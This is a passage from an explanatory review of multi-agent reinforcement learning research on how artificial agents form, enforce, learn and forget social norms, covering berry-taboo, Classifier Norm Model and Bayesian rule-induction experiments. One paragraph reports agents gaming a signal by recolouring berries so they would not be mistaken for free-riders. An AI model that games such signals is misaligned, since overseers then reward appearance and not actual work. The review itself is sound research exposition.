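These learning models explain how a group can come to drive on the same side of the road without a law. They do not need punishment, because two agents that fail to match already do worse as a result. The group therefore forms a convention, and no agent has to take on the burden of enforcing a rule.

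### A taboo on poisonous berries

In the early models, agents punished by choosing one of a few options. In *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (2022), Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues at DeepMind and several universities made punishment a skill that agents had to learn. They placed agents in a small two-dimensional world full of berries. Each agent sees only the coloured pixels around it and can turn, step or fire a beam. Its policy is a neural network, an adjustable function that turns pixels into actions, and at first it acts at random. To punish another agent, it has to get close, aim and fire, and it has to learn that doing so is worthwhile.

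Each population has 12 agents, eight of which play in each 1,000-step episode. Berries come in 24 colours and are worth 4 points each. They grow back quickly, so agents compete little for them. Pink berries are poisonous. A hundred steps after an agent eats one, any further berry is worth only 1 point to it. By then it has eaten many other berries, so it is unlikely to learn by trial and error that the pink one caused the loss, a difficulty known as the credit assignment problem.

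A taboo helps by making the bad consequence come sooner. Köster and his colleagues programmed the world so that an agent that eats a pink berry is immediately marked by a colour change, which the other agents can see but it cannot. An agent that fires the beam at an unmarked agent loses 20 points, and the target loses 35. If the target is marked, it still loses 35, but the shooter gains 15 and the mark disappears, so the group loses 20 points overall.

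A successful shot at a marked agent therefore earns almost as many points as four berries. An offender gains 4 points from a berry and loses 35 if it is hit, so eating a single taboo berry lowers its expected score once the chance of a hit exceeds 4/35, or about 11%.

The researchers compared three conditions: no taboo, a taboo on the poisonous berry, and taboos on both the poisonous berry and a harmless one. They called the taboo on the harmless berry a silly rule, meaning an enforced norm whose content doesn't directly affect anyone's welfare. One of their human examples is the expectation in some societies that men wear trousers and not skirts. They trained 15 populations in each of the two conditions with taboos.

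Agents learned to avoid the poison only when there was a taboo. After the initial learning, groups with a taboo also earned more in total, even after subtracting the rewards lost to punishment. Adding the silly rule raised the total significantly further in only the fourth, fifth and sixth of ten equal training periods, and the difference in the sixth was no longer significant after a correction for making ten comparisons. The silly rule thus made learning faster, but there is no evidence that it permanently raised the group's earnings.

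### Why a pointless rule helped

Shooting an unmarked agent costs both sides points, and the agents first stopped doing this. They then became better at hitting marked agents and punished them far more often. As punishment became effective, agents began to avoid the taboo berries, and punishments fell because there were fewer offenders.

According to Köster and his colleagues, the silly rule helps because it gives agents more practice at enforcement. Chasing and hitting an offender takes the same skill whatever the offence, so practice with one taboo carries over to another. Agents must still learn to comply with each taboo separately, because they have to recognise the particular berry to avoid. A second taboo creates more offenders early in training, so enforcers learn sooner to punish eating the pink berry quickly and reliably, which makes the punishment easier to learn from. Later in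 training, agents with two taboos ate fewer forbidden berries in total than agents with one, even though their world contained twice as many.

The main evidence for this account is the comparison between the two conditions, which differed only in the extra taboo. The researchers also checked whether populations that punished more in the first fifth of training spent less time poisoned in the second fifth. The correlation was strong in populations with one taboo (−0.79), but in those with two it was weaker (−0.39) and could have arisen by chance.

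In a further test, they took agents from various points in training, stopped their learning and put each in a room with only one object. Agents trained with the silly rule were quicker to shoot a marked agent and slower to approach a pink berry, so they weren't avoiding the poison only because of who happened to be nearby.

However, the designers, not the agents, created the taboo. They chose which berries to forbid, and the environment marked offenders and rewarded agents that shot them. Köster and his colleagues acknowledge this, and add that they have not shown that punishment would evolve. A population could hardly have adopted a different taboo, because an agent would have lost 20 points each time it shot an unmarked eater of some other berry. Since every run would end with the same taboo, Anagnou and Salge would call this social scaffolding.

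The agents did learn to enforce and follow someone else's classification. Medieval Iceland had a similar arrangement. An official called the law speaker could publicly label an act as unlawful, but there were no public enforcers, so ordinary citizens had to shun outlaws themselves. Hadfield and Weingast's account of legal order involves the same division of labour.

### Learning what the group punishes

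*A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021; journal version 2023) replaces the predefined taboo with the Classifier Norm Model, in which each agent must infer from other agents' behaviour what the group disapproves of.

Every agent has access to a public record of sanctions. Whenever an agent has another within range of its beam, the record shows disapproval if it fires and approval if it does not. Each entry also includes what the potential punisher saw just before deciding. Vinitsky and colleagues compare this to a shared database of drivers honking at one another, which a self-driving car could use to learn local customs. The record is crude because it treats any failure to punish as approval, and people often let bad behaviour pass, as participants in the Quebec experiment mostly did.

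Each agent trains its own classifier on this record. Let c be what the potential punisher saw, and let z be 1 if it fired and 0 if it did not. The classifier Ψ(c) estimates the probability of disapproval. Training adjusts it to reduce the loss

L = −(1/M) Σ [z log Ψ(c) + (1 − z) log(1 − Ψ(c))],

where M is the number of opportunities and the sum runs over all of them. If an agent fired and the classifier had given this a probability of 90%, the event adds 0.11 to the sum. If the classifier had given it 10%, the event adds 2.30.

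Because shots are much rarer than opportunities to shoot, the researchers draw 32 shots and 1,024 opportunities without a shot for each update, and average the two kinds separately so that they have equal weight. An accurate classifier then gives an act more than 0.5, and so labels it disapproved, if agents shoot those who do it at a higher rate than they shoot targets overall, even if they usually let it pass. For example, if agents fire at 5% of all opportunities but at 8% of those where the target is grey, the classifier will label being grey as disapproved.

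The classifier matters because it changes the agent's reward. On top of what it earns in the game, the agent receives

- +α if it punishes and Ψ(c) is at least 0.5,
- −β if it punishes and Ψ(c) is below 0.5,
- 0 if it does not punish.

An agent gains reward by punishing what it predicts the group would punish, and loses reward by punishing anything else. Since others do the same, a slight early tendency to shoot grey agents can grow into a firm pattern. Vinitsky and colleagues call this a bandwagon effect. Agents need no bonus for complying, because the penalty for being hit by the beam is large enough that they learn to avoid whatever provokes it. An agent that lets an offender go loses nothing, so the model has no equivalent of Axelrod's metanorm.

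### Two games with several possible norms

Vinitsky and colleagues tested the model in two games from Melting Pot, a DeepMind collection of worlds for testing groups of agents. Both games require agents to do some unrewarding work and agree on which work to do.

In Allelopathic Harvest, 16 agents share 384 berry patches, which they can replant in red, green or blue. Each patch produces berries at a rate proportional to the number of patches of its colour, so a colour with n patches has a total output proportional to n². A single colour therefore produces three times as much as an even split (384² = 147,456 units compared with 3 × 128² = 49,152). Half of the agents get 2 points for a red berry, and the other half get 2 for a green one. Any other berry gives an agent 1 point. Everyone gains if the group settles on one colour, but the two halves prefer different colours, and each agent would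 rather eat while others plant.

Clean Up with a start-up problem has a similar structure. Agents earn points by eating apples. The apples grow faster when the group has cleaned up more of one kind of pollution than of the other, so cleaning both kinds equally is no better than cleaning neither.

In both games, an agent's colour shows its recent work. An agent that has just planted red turns red, and one that has been eating without working tends to turn grey. An agent hit by the beam freezes for 25 steps. If it is hit again soon afterwards, it loses 10 points and is removed from the game for another 25 steps. Agents may also shoot for selfish reasons, such as keeping a competitor away from a berry, and these shots also go into the public record as disapproval. A norm could therefore start from a pattern of aggression that had nothing to do with the common good.

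The researchers ran Allelopathic Harvest 20 times and Clean Up 10 times, and compared the results with agents that used the same learning algorithm but got no bonus for punishing in line with the group. They froze the classifier early in training because returns soon fell in Clean Up runs where it kept learning. With the Classifier Norm Model, the dominant colour covered more than half of the patches on average, and in Clean Up the groups settled on one kind of pollution. Total returns rose in both games, even after subtracting the losses from being punished.

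The agents achieved this by changing whom they shot, while taking about as many shots as before in Allelopathic Harvest and more in Clean Up. In Allelopathic Harvest, they hit free-riders and agents planting the second most common colour more often than they hit agents planting the dominant colour. Both differences push agents towards planting the dominant colour.

Different runs of Allelopathic Harvest settled on different colours, including blue, which no agent prefers. If agents happen to plant blue early on and punish those who don't plant, the classifier learns to label planting blue as approved, and the group gets stuck with it. After a full switch to red, half the group would earn twice as much per berry as under blue, and the other half would earn the same.

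Even so, a blue norm can be much better than none. An agent averages 1.33 points per berry if it eats equal numbers of each colour and 1 point under the blue norm, but an all-blue field produces three times as many berries. It therefore yields 2.25 times as many points, before subtracting what agents lose by planting and punishing.

Groups that came close to a single colour mostly stayed there, although one run fell back into complete free-riding late in training and some blue fields drifted slightly. The game never changed, so we can't tell from these runs whether a group would leave blue if, for example, blue berries became poisonous.

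To test how much the public record matters in Clean Up, the researchers also trained each classifier only on sanctions that its agent had observed itself. These agents had lower returns than agents with the full record, probably because each classifier had fewer examples, which made the norm noisier and harder to learn. Their returns were still higher than those of the ordinary agents. This is encouraging for realistic uses, since few communities keep a complete record of sanctions. But the result comes from ten runs of one game, and the agents still received the bonus for punishing as they expected the group to punish.

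### What the group chose and what the designers supplied

The Classifier Norm Model comes closer to forming a norm than the poisonous berry experiment. In Allelopathic Harvest, behaviour becomes more regular, agents punish deviations, and different runs lead to different rules, so the results broadly fit Anagnou and Salge's three criteria. The experiment only partly tests social maintenance, however, because it removed the comparison agents' motive to punish with the group but still let them shoot one another. The game also rewards agreement directly through faster growth, which could help keep one colour dominant even without punishment.

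Unlike the pricing programs, these agents also have something resembling a normative expectation, because the classifier predicts what the group would disapprove of. The resemblance is limited, because the classifier predicts only shots. It could not distinguish a group that punishes free-riding out of conviction from one whose members shoot grey agents because everybody else does.

Within this system, the group selects the content of the norm. The designers supply most of the rest:

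- They provide a beam that can hurt another agent.
- They stipulate that firing it means disapproval, and that every agent treats it as such.
- They make past behaviour visible through colour, which the classifier needs because it sees only a single image.
- They reward agents for punishing in line with the group.

In an earlier version of Allelopathic Harvest, productive agents could turn grey because there was little left to replant, and they learned to recolour berries rapidly so that others would not mistake them for free-riders. The designers changed the colouring rule to stop this. This shows that agents can respond to the sign of compliance instead of the work it is supposed to represent.

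The bonus for punishing is the most important of these additions because it largely removes the problem Axelrod began with. Vinitsky and colleagues justify the bonus by citing evidence that people are intrinsically motivated to disapprove of what their group disapproves of. That is a reasonable defence if the aim is to model what such a motive leads to, but it leaves open whether agents without the motive would develop it.

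Köster and colleagues suggest that if agents also punished those who failed to punish, even a small tendency to conform could provide the missing reward. They expect their agents would learn to punish non-punishers if the environment marked such agents as offenders, but the designers would then be building a metanorm into the environment as well as a taboo.

### From emergence to design

These experiments date from the early 2020s, and much of the newer work tries to steer which norms emerge. *Adaptive Accountability in Networked MAS* (2025) describes a shift in the field from explaining norms to constructing them. It cites a study by Tzeng and colleagues in which telling others about a norm, or hinting at it, established the norm faster than punishment alone. In *Bottom-Up Reputation Promotes Cooperation with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), agents learn how to assign reputations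 to one another, whereas designers have often fixed in advance how an act should raise or lower an agent's reputation.

Agents that settle on a blue field show why a designer might want to steer the norms agents learn. In *Operationalising Rawlsian Ethics for Fairness in Norm-Learning Agents*, Woodgate, Marshall and Ajmeri (2025) argue that agents that learn only from existing behaviour may perpetuate unfair norms, because what a society does doesn't prove what it ought to do. Their agents follow a principle from the philosopher John Rawls that gives priority to whoever is worst off. Four agents each gather berries from their own plot, and some plots grow more berries than others. They can eat the berries or throw them to one another. After each action, an agent's ethics module adds 0.4 to its reward if the action improved the position of the worst-off agent, and subtracts 0.4 if the agent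 could have improved it but did not.

The comparison agents had no ethics module, but they were also rewarded for throwing berries. Over 2,000 episodes, the Rawlsian groups learned more rules about sharing, such as throwing a berry when one is healthy and a neighbour is doing badly. Well-being, a measure based on health and stored berries, became more equal, with its Gini index (0 means perfect equality) falling from 0.20 to 0.10. The well-being of the worst-off agent rose from 7.18 to 10.82, and the total rose from 51.50 to 59.80. Groups survived only slightly longer, for 48.2 of a possible 50 steps compared with 47.4.

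Woodgate and colleagues count a behaviour as a norm once 90% of agents have adopted it, a common criterion in this field. This measures how widespread the behaviour is, but not whether agents hold one another to it. In their model, each agent is sanctioned by its own ethics module, so no other agent has to react. The result could be closer to a shared conscience that the designers installed than to a norm that the group enforces. It is fairer than a blue field, but the group has less say in its content.

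*The fitness landscape of social norms in social dilemmas* (Puelma Touzel, 2026), a theoretical paper, connects such experiments with evolutionary game theory. It represents a norm as instructions for what a player should do on seeing a given signal, paired with expectations about what the other player will do on seeing theirs. This representation explicitly includes empirical expectations, unlike a Q-learning program's estimates. The paper also describes norms that hold without punishment.

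In an example with payoffs in the range that Puelma Touzel analyses, two drivers approach a crossing. If both stop, they get 3 each. If only one goes, that driver gets 4 and the other gets 1. If both go, they crash and get 0. Each driver sees only their own light. Both lights are red a third of the time. Otherwise one is red and the other green, and each driver is equally likely to get the green. A driver who sees green knows that the other will stop, and gets 4 by going. A driver who sees red knows that the other is equally likely to stop or go. Stopping and going then both bring 2 on average, so the driver gains nothing by breaking the rule. Drivers who follow the lights average 2.67 points, compared with 2 in the equilibrium where each chooses at random.

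The norm depends on how often the different signals occur. If both lights were red more than a third of the time, a driver who saw red would do better to go, and following the lights would no longer be an equilibrium, even with the same payoffs and possible actions.

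## Can agents learn a community's norms by watching it?

When a norm works well, newcomers see little punishment to learn from. In the poisonous berry experiment, punishments became rarer as agents learned to avoid the taboo berries, so an agent that arrived late would have seen mostly compliance. People can often learn a rule just by watching others comply. A visitor to a foreign cafeteria who sees one diner after another return their tray can guess that people ought to return trays, even if they never see anyone told off for leaving one.

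Walking across a room to return a tray is a nuisance, so someone who sees people do it can reasonably guess that a norm is involved. One person who does it may just like tidiness, but if several strangers do it, a shared rule is a better explanation. Tan and Ong (2019), in *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior*, proposed that people reason this way, treating norms as common to everyone in a setting and desires as personal. They asked 200 Americans about a diner who might return a tray and a pedestrian who might drop litter. In the tray story, participants thought a norm less likely after the diner left the tray behind, and more likely again if a bystander then objected.

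The study supports the general idea better than any exact version of it. Participants' other answers implied that norms affect behavior directly as well as by changing what people want, but the model that best predicted their conclusions about the trays left out the direct effect.

### Rules, costs and plans

In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, Oldenburg and Tan (2024) built artificial agents that each assume the others follow some shared set of rules while pursuing their own interests, and try to infer those rules. The agents do not punish each other. Oldenburg and Tan call the setting a norm-augmented Markov game, meaning a Markov game in which each agent also has beliefs about norms and gets less reward when it breaks a norm it believes in.

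A norm here is a yes/no function ν of an agent's history, meaning the states it has passed through and what it did in them. The function gives 1 if the history h violates the norm and 0 if it complies. The agent then maximises

R′ = R − Σ P(ν) C(ν) ν(h),

where R is its ordinary reward, P(ν) is its current belief that the norm is in force, C(ν) is the cost of a violation, and the sum runs over all candidate norms. An agent that is 60% sure of a rule with a cost of 1 therefore loses 0.6 by breaking it. The formula resembles the one in NormGym, but there the newcomer pays when the community sanctions it. Here the cost is internal, and the agent pays it even if nobody is watching.

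The agents live among apple orchards beside a river. An apple gives a reward of 1, and each action reduces it by 0.01. Apples grow back faster when there are more apples around them, and more slowly as the river gets dirty, so some agent has to clean it. Each agent has its own marked territory and looks like a cleaner, a farmer or an "egalitarian". The markings have no physical effect, so an agent can walk onto a neighbour's land and take the apples.

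Rules are either prohibitions or obligations. A prohibition forbids an action that has a certain result, such as moving onto a cell that holds an apple on someone else's land. An obligation has a trigger, a goal and a deadline. For example, once the river is more than 30% polluted, a cleaner must clean it within 20 steps.

An agent chooses its actions by planning ahead with a model of the world. Normally it looks for apples and penalizes plans that violate a prohibition. When an obligation takes effect, it stops collecting apples and plans how to reach the required goal, while still avoiding what is forbidden. If several obligations apply, it handles them in the order they arose.

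One option for an agent that is unsure of the rules is to obey only those it is at least 95% sure of. Another is to draw a new set of rules every 10 or 15 steps, including each rule with a probability equal to the agent's belief in it, and obey that set until the next draw. The second method makes agents try out rules they are unsure of.

### What one detour is worth as evidence

After seeing another agent take an action a, the learner updates its belief in each candidate rule by Bayes' rule:

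P(ν | a) ∝ P(a | ν) P(ν).

To find P(a | ν), the learner calculates how valuable each action would be to the other agent if ν were the only rule in force. It assumes that the other agent picks an action of value Q with probability proportional to e^Q, so higher-value actions are more likely but not certain.

Suppose a hungry agent comes to an apple on a neighbour's land and either steps onto the apple's cell or walks round it. The candidate rule forbids taking the apple, and breaking the rule lowers the agent's payoff by 1. The two possibilities compare as follows on immediate payoffs alone.

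| | No rule | Rule in force |
|---|---|---|
| Value of taking the apple | 0.99 | −0.01 |
| Value of walking round it | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Probability of walking round it | 27% | 50% |

Oldenburg and Tan's agents start with a 5% belief in each rule, or odds of 1 to 19. An agent is 1.86 times as likely to detour around an apple if a rule forbids taking it, so seeing one detour raises the odds to 1.86 to 19, a belief of 8.9%. If the agent had taken the apple, the belief would have dropped to 3.5%. After nine detours and no violations, the belief is 93%, and the tenth detour raises it above the 95% threshold. The ten detours can come from one agent or several, because the learner assumes that all agents follow the same rules.

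The strength of the evidence depends on how much the learner assumes others dislike breaking rules. If it set that dislike at 3 instead of 1, five detours would be enough.

### Learning too many rules

Oldenburg and Tan ran four experiments, with 13 runs in each condition. In the first, a newcomer watched three experienced agents follow two prohibitions and three obligations for 300 steps. The newcomer had to find these five norms among 68 candidates, which the researchers generated by combining features of the world with numerical thresholds.

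The newcomer eventually learned most of the norms. The exception was the farmer's obligation to pay a cleaner in apples, for which the average belief was only about 0.4 at the end. Paying was hard because the farmer had to run after the cleaner, and the newcomer often concluded that there was no such rule because it could not distinguish an agent that failed to comply from one that had no obligation.

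By the end, the newcomer had accepted 83% of the true norms (its recall), but only 32% of the rules it had accepted were true (its precision). It had accepted roughly four true norms and nine false ones. After 75 steps, recall had been 25% and precision 47%, so further watching added more false rules than true ones. When only one norm was in force, precision was 6%, which again implies about nine false rules.

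Oldenburg and Tan found two main causes when they inspected the runs. The first was that the newcomer mistook regularities of the environment for rules. For example, it came to believe that agents must not move when the river is more than 55% polluted. The others cleaned the river regularly, so it rarely got that dirty, and the newcomer never saw anyone break the supposed rule. This mistake does no harm while the river stays clean. But if the others stopped cleaning, an agent with this belief would have a reason to stand still just when the river needed cleaning.

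The second cause was that the newcomer scored overlapping rules separately. The list has seven versions of the cleaner's obligation, with thresholds from 30% to 60% pollution, and a cleaner that acts at 30% satisfies all seven. Once one version explains the behaviour, the others should get little credit for it. But considering all 68 rules jointly would mean comparing too many combinations to be practical, so Oldenburg and Tan updated each rule as if it were the only one, and every version got full credit. These errors matter less in practice, since an agent that cleans at 30% already does what the weaker rules require, but the precision score still counts them as mistakes.

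### Why watching was so quick

Learning from punishment took far longer in the Classifier Norm Model. Vinitsky and colleagues trained their classifiers for 50 million steps, then froze them and kept training the agents until about 450 million steps. But those agents started with no knowledge of their world and had to learn to see, plant and aim. They were also forming a norm, whereas Oldenburg and Tan's newcomer only had to identify existing ones.

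NormGym is a somewhat closer comparison because its norms already exist. Li and colleagues trained a separate reinforcement learning agent on each norm for a million steps. The better of two network designs completed its errands without a violation in 12.7% of tests in its training layout and 2% in new layouts. The other design completed every errand when the researchers removed the penalties for violations and collisions, so the errands themselves were not too difficult to learn.

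Oldenburg and Tan's newcomer learns quickly partly because its designers give it knowledge of how the world works, a view of everything the other agents do, and a reasonably accurate model of those agents. Its speed also requires extra computation, since it must plan from other agents' points of view under each candidate rule. The designers also give it two other things that are especially important for norm change.

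One limit is that the newcomer can learn only norms on its list of 68 possible rules. If apples began to spread a disease and the experienced agents started keeping two cells apart, the newcomer could never learn the new norm, because none of the rules involves distance from other agents. A longer list would help, but it would also include more false rules that the newcomer might accept.

Oldenburg and Tan also assume that agents want to comply. They defend this on the grounds that designers can often make machines want to follow norms, and they see a role for sanctions where designers can't control agents' motives. They note that a high enough penalty for violating a norm guarantees that the norm is stable once agents are sufficiently sure of it. This would make harmful norms as stable as useful ones.

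The second experiment compared groups in which the experienced agents followed all five norms with groups in which they followed none. With the norms, the agents collected more total reward and far fewer orchards dried up. Cleaning the river helped a lot, while a ban on picking apples where few were left made little difference. Since the researchers chose the norms and three of the four agents already followed them, the experiment mainly shows that the norms were useful, and is weak evidence that learners would find useful norms for themselves.

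### How a group forgot its obligations

The third experiment tested whether norms persist after the agents that first held them die. It used six agents, two in each role, with limited lifespans and staggered ages. Three were experienced at the start. When an agent died, a newcomer took over its role, starting with a belief of 5% in every rule.

Groups kept the prohibition against picking apples where few were left, even when agents lived for only 50 steps. But they forgot all three obligations, and did not reliably retain them even when agents lived for 600 steps. This surprised Oldenburg and Tan, since a newcomer in the first experiment had learned most obligations within 300 steps.

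They suggest two reasons why obligations were harder to learn than prohibitions. First, everyone has to obey a prohibition, so a newcomer can learn it from five others, but it can learn an obligation that applies to one role from only one agent. Second, agents randomly drew a new set of rules to follow every 10 steps, and an agent that failed to draw an obligation abandoned it halfway. An agent that is 80% sure of an obligation has an 80% chance of drawing it each time, so if the obligation takes 30 steps to fulfil, the chance of drawing it three times in a row is 0.8³, or about half. Observers then see fewer completed obligations, become less sure of the rule, and comply less themselves. Even agents that had once followed an obligation could stop following it this way.

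This was drift, in which a norm changes or disappears through turnover, chance and imperfect learning, without any event that bears on it. The group stopped requiring cleaning even though the river still needed it and nothing had made the norm less useful. Someone who saw only the outcome could mistake this for norm revision, because the members' beliefs and conduct had both changed.

If an event causes a group to revise its norms, the change should follow the event, affect the norms the event bears on more than others, and be absent from a similar group that the event never reached. The international survey of hand washing and other norms during the pandemic found more change in the norms related to the pandemic, but it had no unaffected group for comparison. That comparison is easy in a simulation, because researchers can copy a population and expose only one copy to the event.

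*A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* contrasts how proverbs and implicit norms change. Proverbs change without anyone planning it, and survive more because they are memorable than because they are useful. Implicit norms are usually hard to change on purpose, but sometimes shift quickly after an outside event, as when people began wearing masks during the pandemic.

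*A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) conjectures that populations tend to keep established norms, that newcomers adopt them, and that only collective action can change them. Among Oldenburg and Tan's agents, the prohibition behaved as predicted, but the obligations were forgotten without any collective action. The forgotten obligations don't decisively refute the conjecture, because it relies on sanctions to maintain norms and teach them to newcomers, and these agents had no sanctions.

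### Agreement from nothing

In the fourth experiment, three agents started together with no established norms. Each tried out rules at random and watched the others do the same. When one agent happened to follow a rule, the others believed in it more strongly and so became more likely to follow it too.

Oldenburg and Tan tracked the arithmetic and geometric means of the agents' beliefs in the rules that eventually emerged. If two agents are 95% sure of a rule and a third is only 1% sure, the arithmetic mean is 64% but the geometric mean is 21%, so the geometric mean is high only when every agent believes the rule. The arithmetic mean rose gradually, and the geometric mean then climbed sharply as the last unconvinced agents came to believe the rules.

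Many of the resulting rules were silly. In about eight of the 13 runs, agents came to believe that they must not move when the river was more than 60% polluted, and in about six that they must not move while facing east. Such rules can persist because an internal penalty reduces an agent's reward when it breaks a rule it believes in, whatever the rule's purpose. A more useful rule, that egalitarians should clean the river, also emerged in about eight runs.

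These shared rules are not yet social norms if the definition requires members to react to one another's conduct. An agent that turned east and walked on would weaken the others' belief in the rule, but none of them would object. The candidate rules included one to sanction anyone who breaks a norm, but the experiments gave agents no way to punish.

### Extensions

Li, Petruchik and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Agent Norm Perception and Induction in Distributed Healthcare*, adapted the method to a simulated clinic based on records from a vertigo clinic in Rostov-on-Don. Agents had to learn one protocol for using three particular diagnostic tests and another for attending teaching sessions at regular intervals. Each run mixed these with six invalid rules. To keep agents from adopting silly rules, the researchers had them act on their beliefs every 100 steps and adjust each belief according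 to how well the rule worked. Ten agents learned the diagnostic protocol within about 1,500 steps. In a longer run with 20 agents, average belief reached 0.87 for the tests and 0.80 for the teaching sessions, the two highest averages of all the rules.

The check worked because the simulation rewarded agents for following the real protocols and penalized them for violations. That makes sense in a clinic, where a good protocol should benefit patients. The check would be a poor way to learn ordinary social norms, because many of them bring no benefit apart from avoiding disapproval, and a newcomer that dropped every rule without a practical benefit would soon offend people.

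Two more recent projects relax assumptions that Oldenburg and Tan made about other agents. Oldenburg and Tan's learner needs roughly accurate information about the other agents' goals before it can distinguish a norm from a preference. In *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026) infer shared constraints and individual preferences together by watching experts who pursue different goals.

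Oldenburg and Tan's learner also assumes that everyone else already knows the norms for certain. Wynn and colleagues instead ask a language model, acting as a newcomer, to infer what each member thinks the norm is and whether that member is teaching or enforcing it. The difference could matter when a norm is changing, because a learner that assumes everyone agrees cannot represent a community divided between an old rule and a new one.

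Oldenburg and Tan did not change a rule partway through a run, so their experiments do not show how quickly a learner would notice such a change. The update treats old and new observations alike as evidence about one fixed set of rules, which would slow the learner down. They leave adapting norms to future work, and suggest that agents follow learned rules in familiar situations, adjust them in new ones, and agree on new norms when that is feasible and worth the effort.

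## What keeps a trained agent from revising a norm it has learned?

Oldenburg and Tan's learner would be slow to detect that a rule was no longer in force. The agents in Vinitsky and colleagues' Classifier Norm Model could hardly have detected this at all, because their classifiers stopped learning after 50 million steps, about a ninth of the way through training.

### A ban that works leaves no evidence

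Vinitsky and colleagues let the classifier keep learning in ten runs of Clean Up. The group's returns rose sharply early in training and then quickly fell. The researchers could not establish why, but they offer two possible explanations.

One obstacle is that random punishment misleads the classifier. Agents stop free-riding quickly, within the first 100 million steps, but while they are learning they still take some actions at random, including firing the beam. If punishment declines more slowly than free-riding, a growing share of shots hits agents doing useful work, and the classifier may learn to classify their behavior as punishable. The way it weights its data makes this more likely. If everyone cleans and all the remaining shots are random, cleaners are shot at exactly the average rate. This puts the classifier's estimate right at the threshold for a punishment bonus, and a little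 noise can push it over.

The other explanation is catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses earlier knowledge while it learns from new data. Once punishment has eliminated free-riding, the classifier gets no new examples of it to reinforce what it learned. It may then stop recommending that agents punish free-riding, and free-riding can return.

In both explanations, the problem arises because the norm works. Freezing the classifier avoids this problem but makes the group's labels permanent. Agents can still change how they punish and comply, but they keep earning a bonus for punishing whatever the group disapproved of at step 50 million. In most of the experiments, an agent lost twice as much for punishing against the classifier as it gained for punishing in line with it. A group with reason to change its norm would have to do so despite these incentives.

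Even a classifier that kept learning and never forgot anything could miss the end of a ban. The public record gains an entry about an act only when an agent does it within range of another agent. If everyone avoids the act, they could all stop being willing to punish it without anyone finding out. In the poisonous berry experiment, eating a taboo berry raised an agent's expected reward only if the chance of being punished was below about 11%. An agent that put the chance at 50% would have had no reason to eat one, and so no way to discover that the chance had dropped to zero.

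Learners that infer rules by watching others have a further difficulty revising them, because they count avoidance as evidence for the rule. Suppose three of Oldenburg and Tan's agents walk around an apple only because each thinks the other two hold a rule against taking it. Each assumes the others know the norms, so every detour strengthens that belief in the other two. This resembles the pluralistic ignorance behind the veil.

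Somebody has to break a rule to find out whether it still holds, and whoever breaks it risks punishment while the whole group learns the answer. Newcomers may test rules by accident, since they break ones they don't know. A group with some turnover could therefore discover more easily that a ban has lapsed, though turnover also made Oldenburg and Tan's agents forget useful obligations.

Shukla, Jaiswal and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Social Learning*, prove that an agent can predict others well and still adapt badly when they change. In their example, a partner starts as one type and later becomes another. Each learner's usual action reveals nothing about the partner, but the learner occasionally takes another action that produces a signal. One learner has a model in which the two types give different signals. The other has a cruder model in which both types usually give the first type's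 signal.

Suppose each model allows a 10% chance of an unexpected signal, and the learner always assigns each type a probability of at least 10%. Before the change, the cruder model assigns 90% probability to every signal that arrives, while the better one assigns at most 82% because it allows for the second type. After the change, a learner using the better model recognises the new type within two signals, but one using the cruder model never does, because its signals cannot distinguish the types. A high score for predicting the current norm is therefore poor evidence that an agent would notice a new one.

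### Forgetting too much and learning too little

Catastrophic forgetting affects more than norms. *Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes continual learning, or learning tasks one after another, as a major unsolved problem in machine learning.

*MEAL* (Tomilin, van den Boogaard and colleagues, 2025) measured forgetting in teams of agents that cook and deliver soup in a series of kitchens with different layouts. Each team was scored against the best that a single agent could achieve in the same kitchen. Teams that just kept training averaged 0.05 across all the easy kitchens by the end, so they had lost almost everything they had learned earlier. Teams that used Online EWC, a method that penalises changes to the weights that earlier tasks relied on, averaged 1.61 and forgot almost nothing. Cooperation was harder to retain with more agents, more difficult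 kitchens and changing partners.

Such a method might have kept Vinitsky and colleagues' classifier from forgetting free-riders, but it would preserve an outdated label just as well. MEAL rewards a team for still knowing every earlier kitchen at the end of the series. But after a norm changes, the group needs its members to stop applying the old one. A learner that protects all its old knowledge needs another signal, such as an unpunished violation, to distinguish a ban that has ended from one it just hasn't encountered recently.

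After long training, networks can also lose plasticity, the ability to learn new things. Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, trained language models on eight languages in turn, using 5 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) per language, and repeated the cycle up to 48 times. After every cycle, they trained a copy of the model on Vietnamese, which was not among the eight, and measured how quickly it learned.

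At first, practice with other languages helped the larger models learn Vietnamese, but eventually every model became slower at it. The two smallest, with 5 and 12 million parameters, got worse right after the first cycle, while one with 83 million began to decline only after the seventh. The researchers estimate that the decline starts later in larger models, but that this delay grows less than in proportion to size, so scale alone is unlikely to prevent the problem. The decline also appeared in models trained on a constant mixture of languages, which suggests that an agent could lose plasticity even in a world that never changes. The largest model had 314 million parameters, far fewer than current commercial models, so applying the results to those is an extrapolation.

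In *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026) added noise to what simulated robots observed and did. The noise could speed up the loss of plasticity in harder tasks, while it sometimes helped preserve plasticity in easier ones. Sanctions are noisy too, but nobody appears to have tested whether noisy sanctions have the same effect.

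Researchers do not know exactly why networks lose the ability to learn, according to *AltNet* (2025), which lists several remedies. Some limit how training can change the weights, some reset the parts of the network that contribute least, and others keep several networks and reset them in turn. The last approach needs more than one network because a complete reset restores the ability to learn but erases everything the network knew. The pace of change may also matter. *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) notes that most studies switch tasks abruptly, and reports that blending one task gradually into the next largely avoids the loss. An agent might therefore adapt better when a custom fades over years than when a ruling ends it overnight.

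### One hundred observations or six

A learner with perfect memory and full plasticity can still hold on to an old norm for a long time because it has seen so much evidence for it. Suppose an agent starts with even odds that a norm is in force, then makes 100 observations that each favour "in force" by 2 to 1. If it assumes that norms never change, each observation doubles the odds, which end up at 2¹⁰⁰ to 1. If the norm then lapses, each contrary observation halves the odds, so the agent needs 100 of them to get back to even odds.

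Glaze, Kable and Gold (2015), in *Normative evidence accumulation in unpredictable environments*, derive the best way to update a belief about something that may change. Let H be the chance of a change at each step, and let O be the current odds that the norm is in force. Before the next observation, the agent adjusts the odds to
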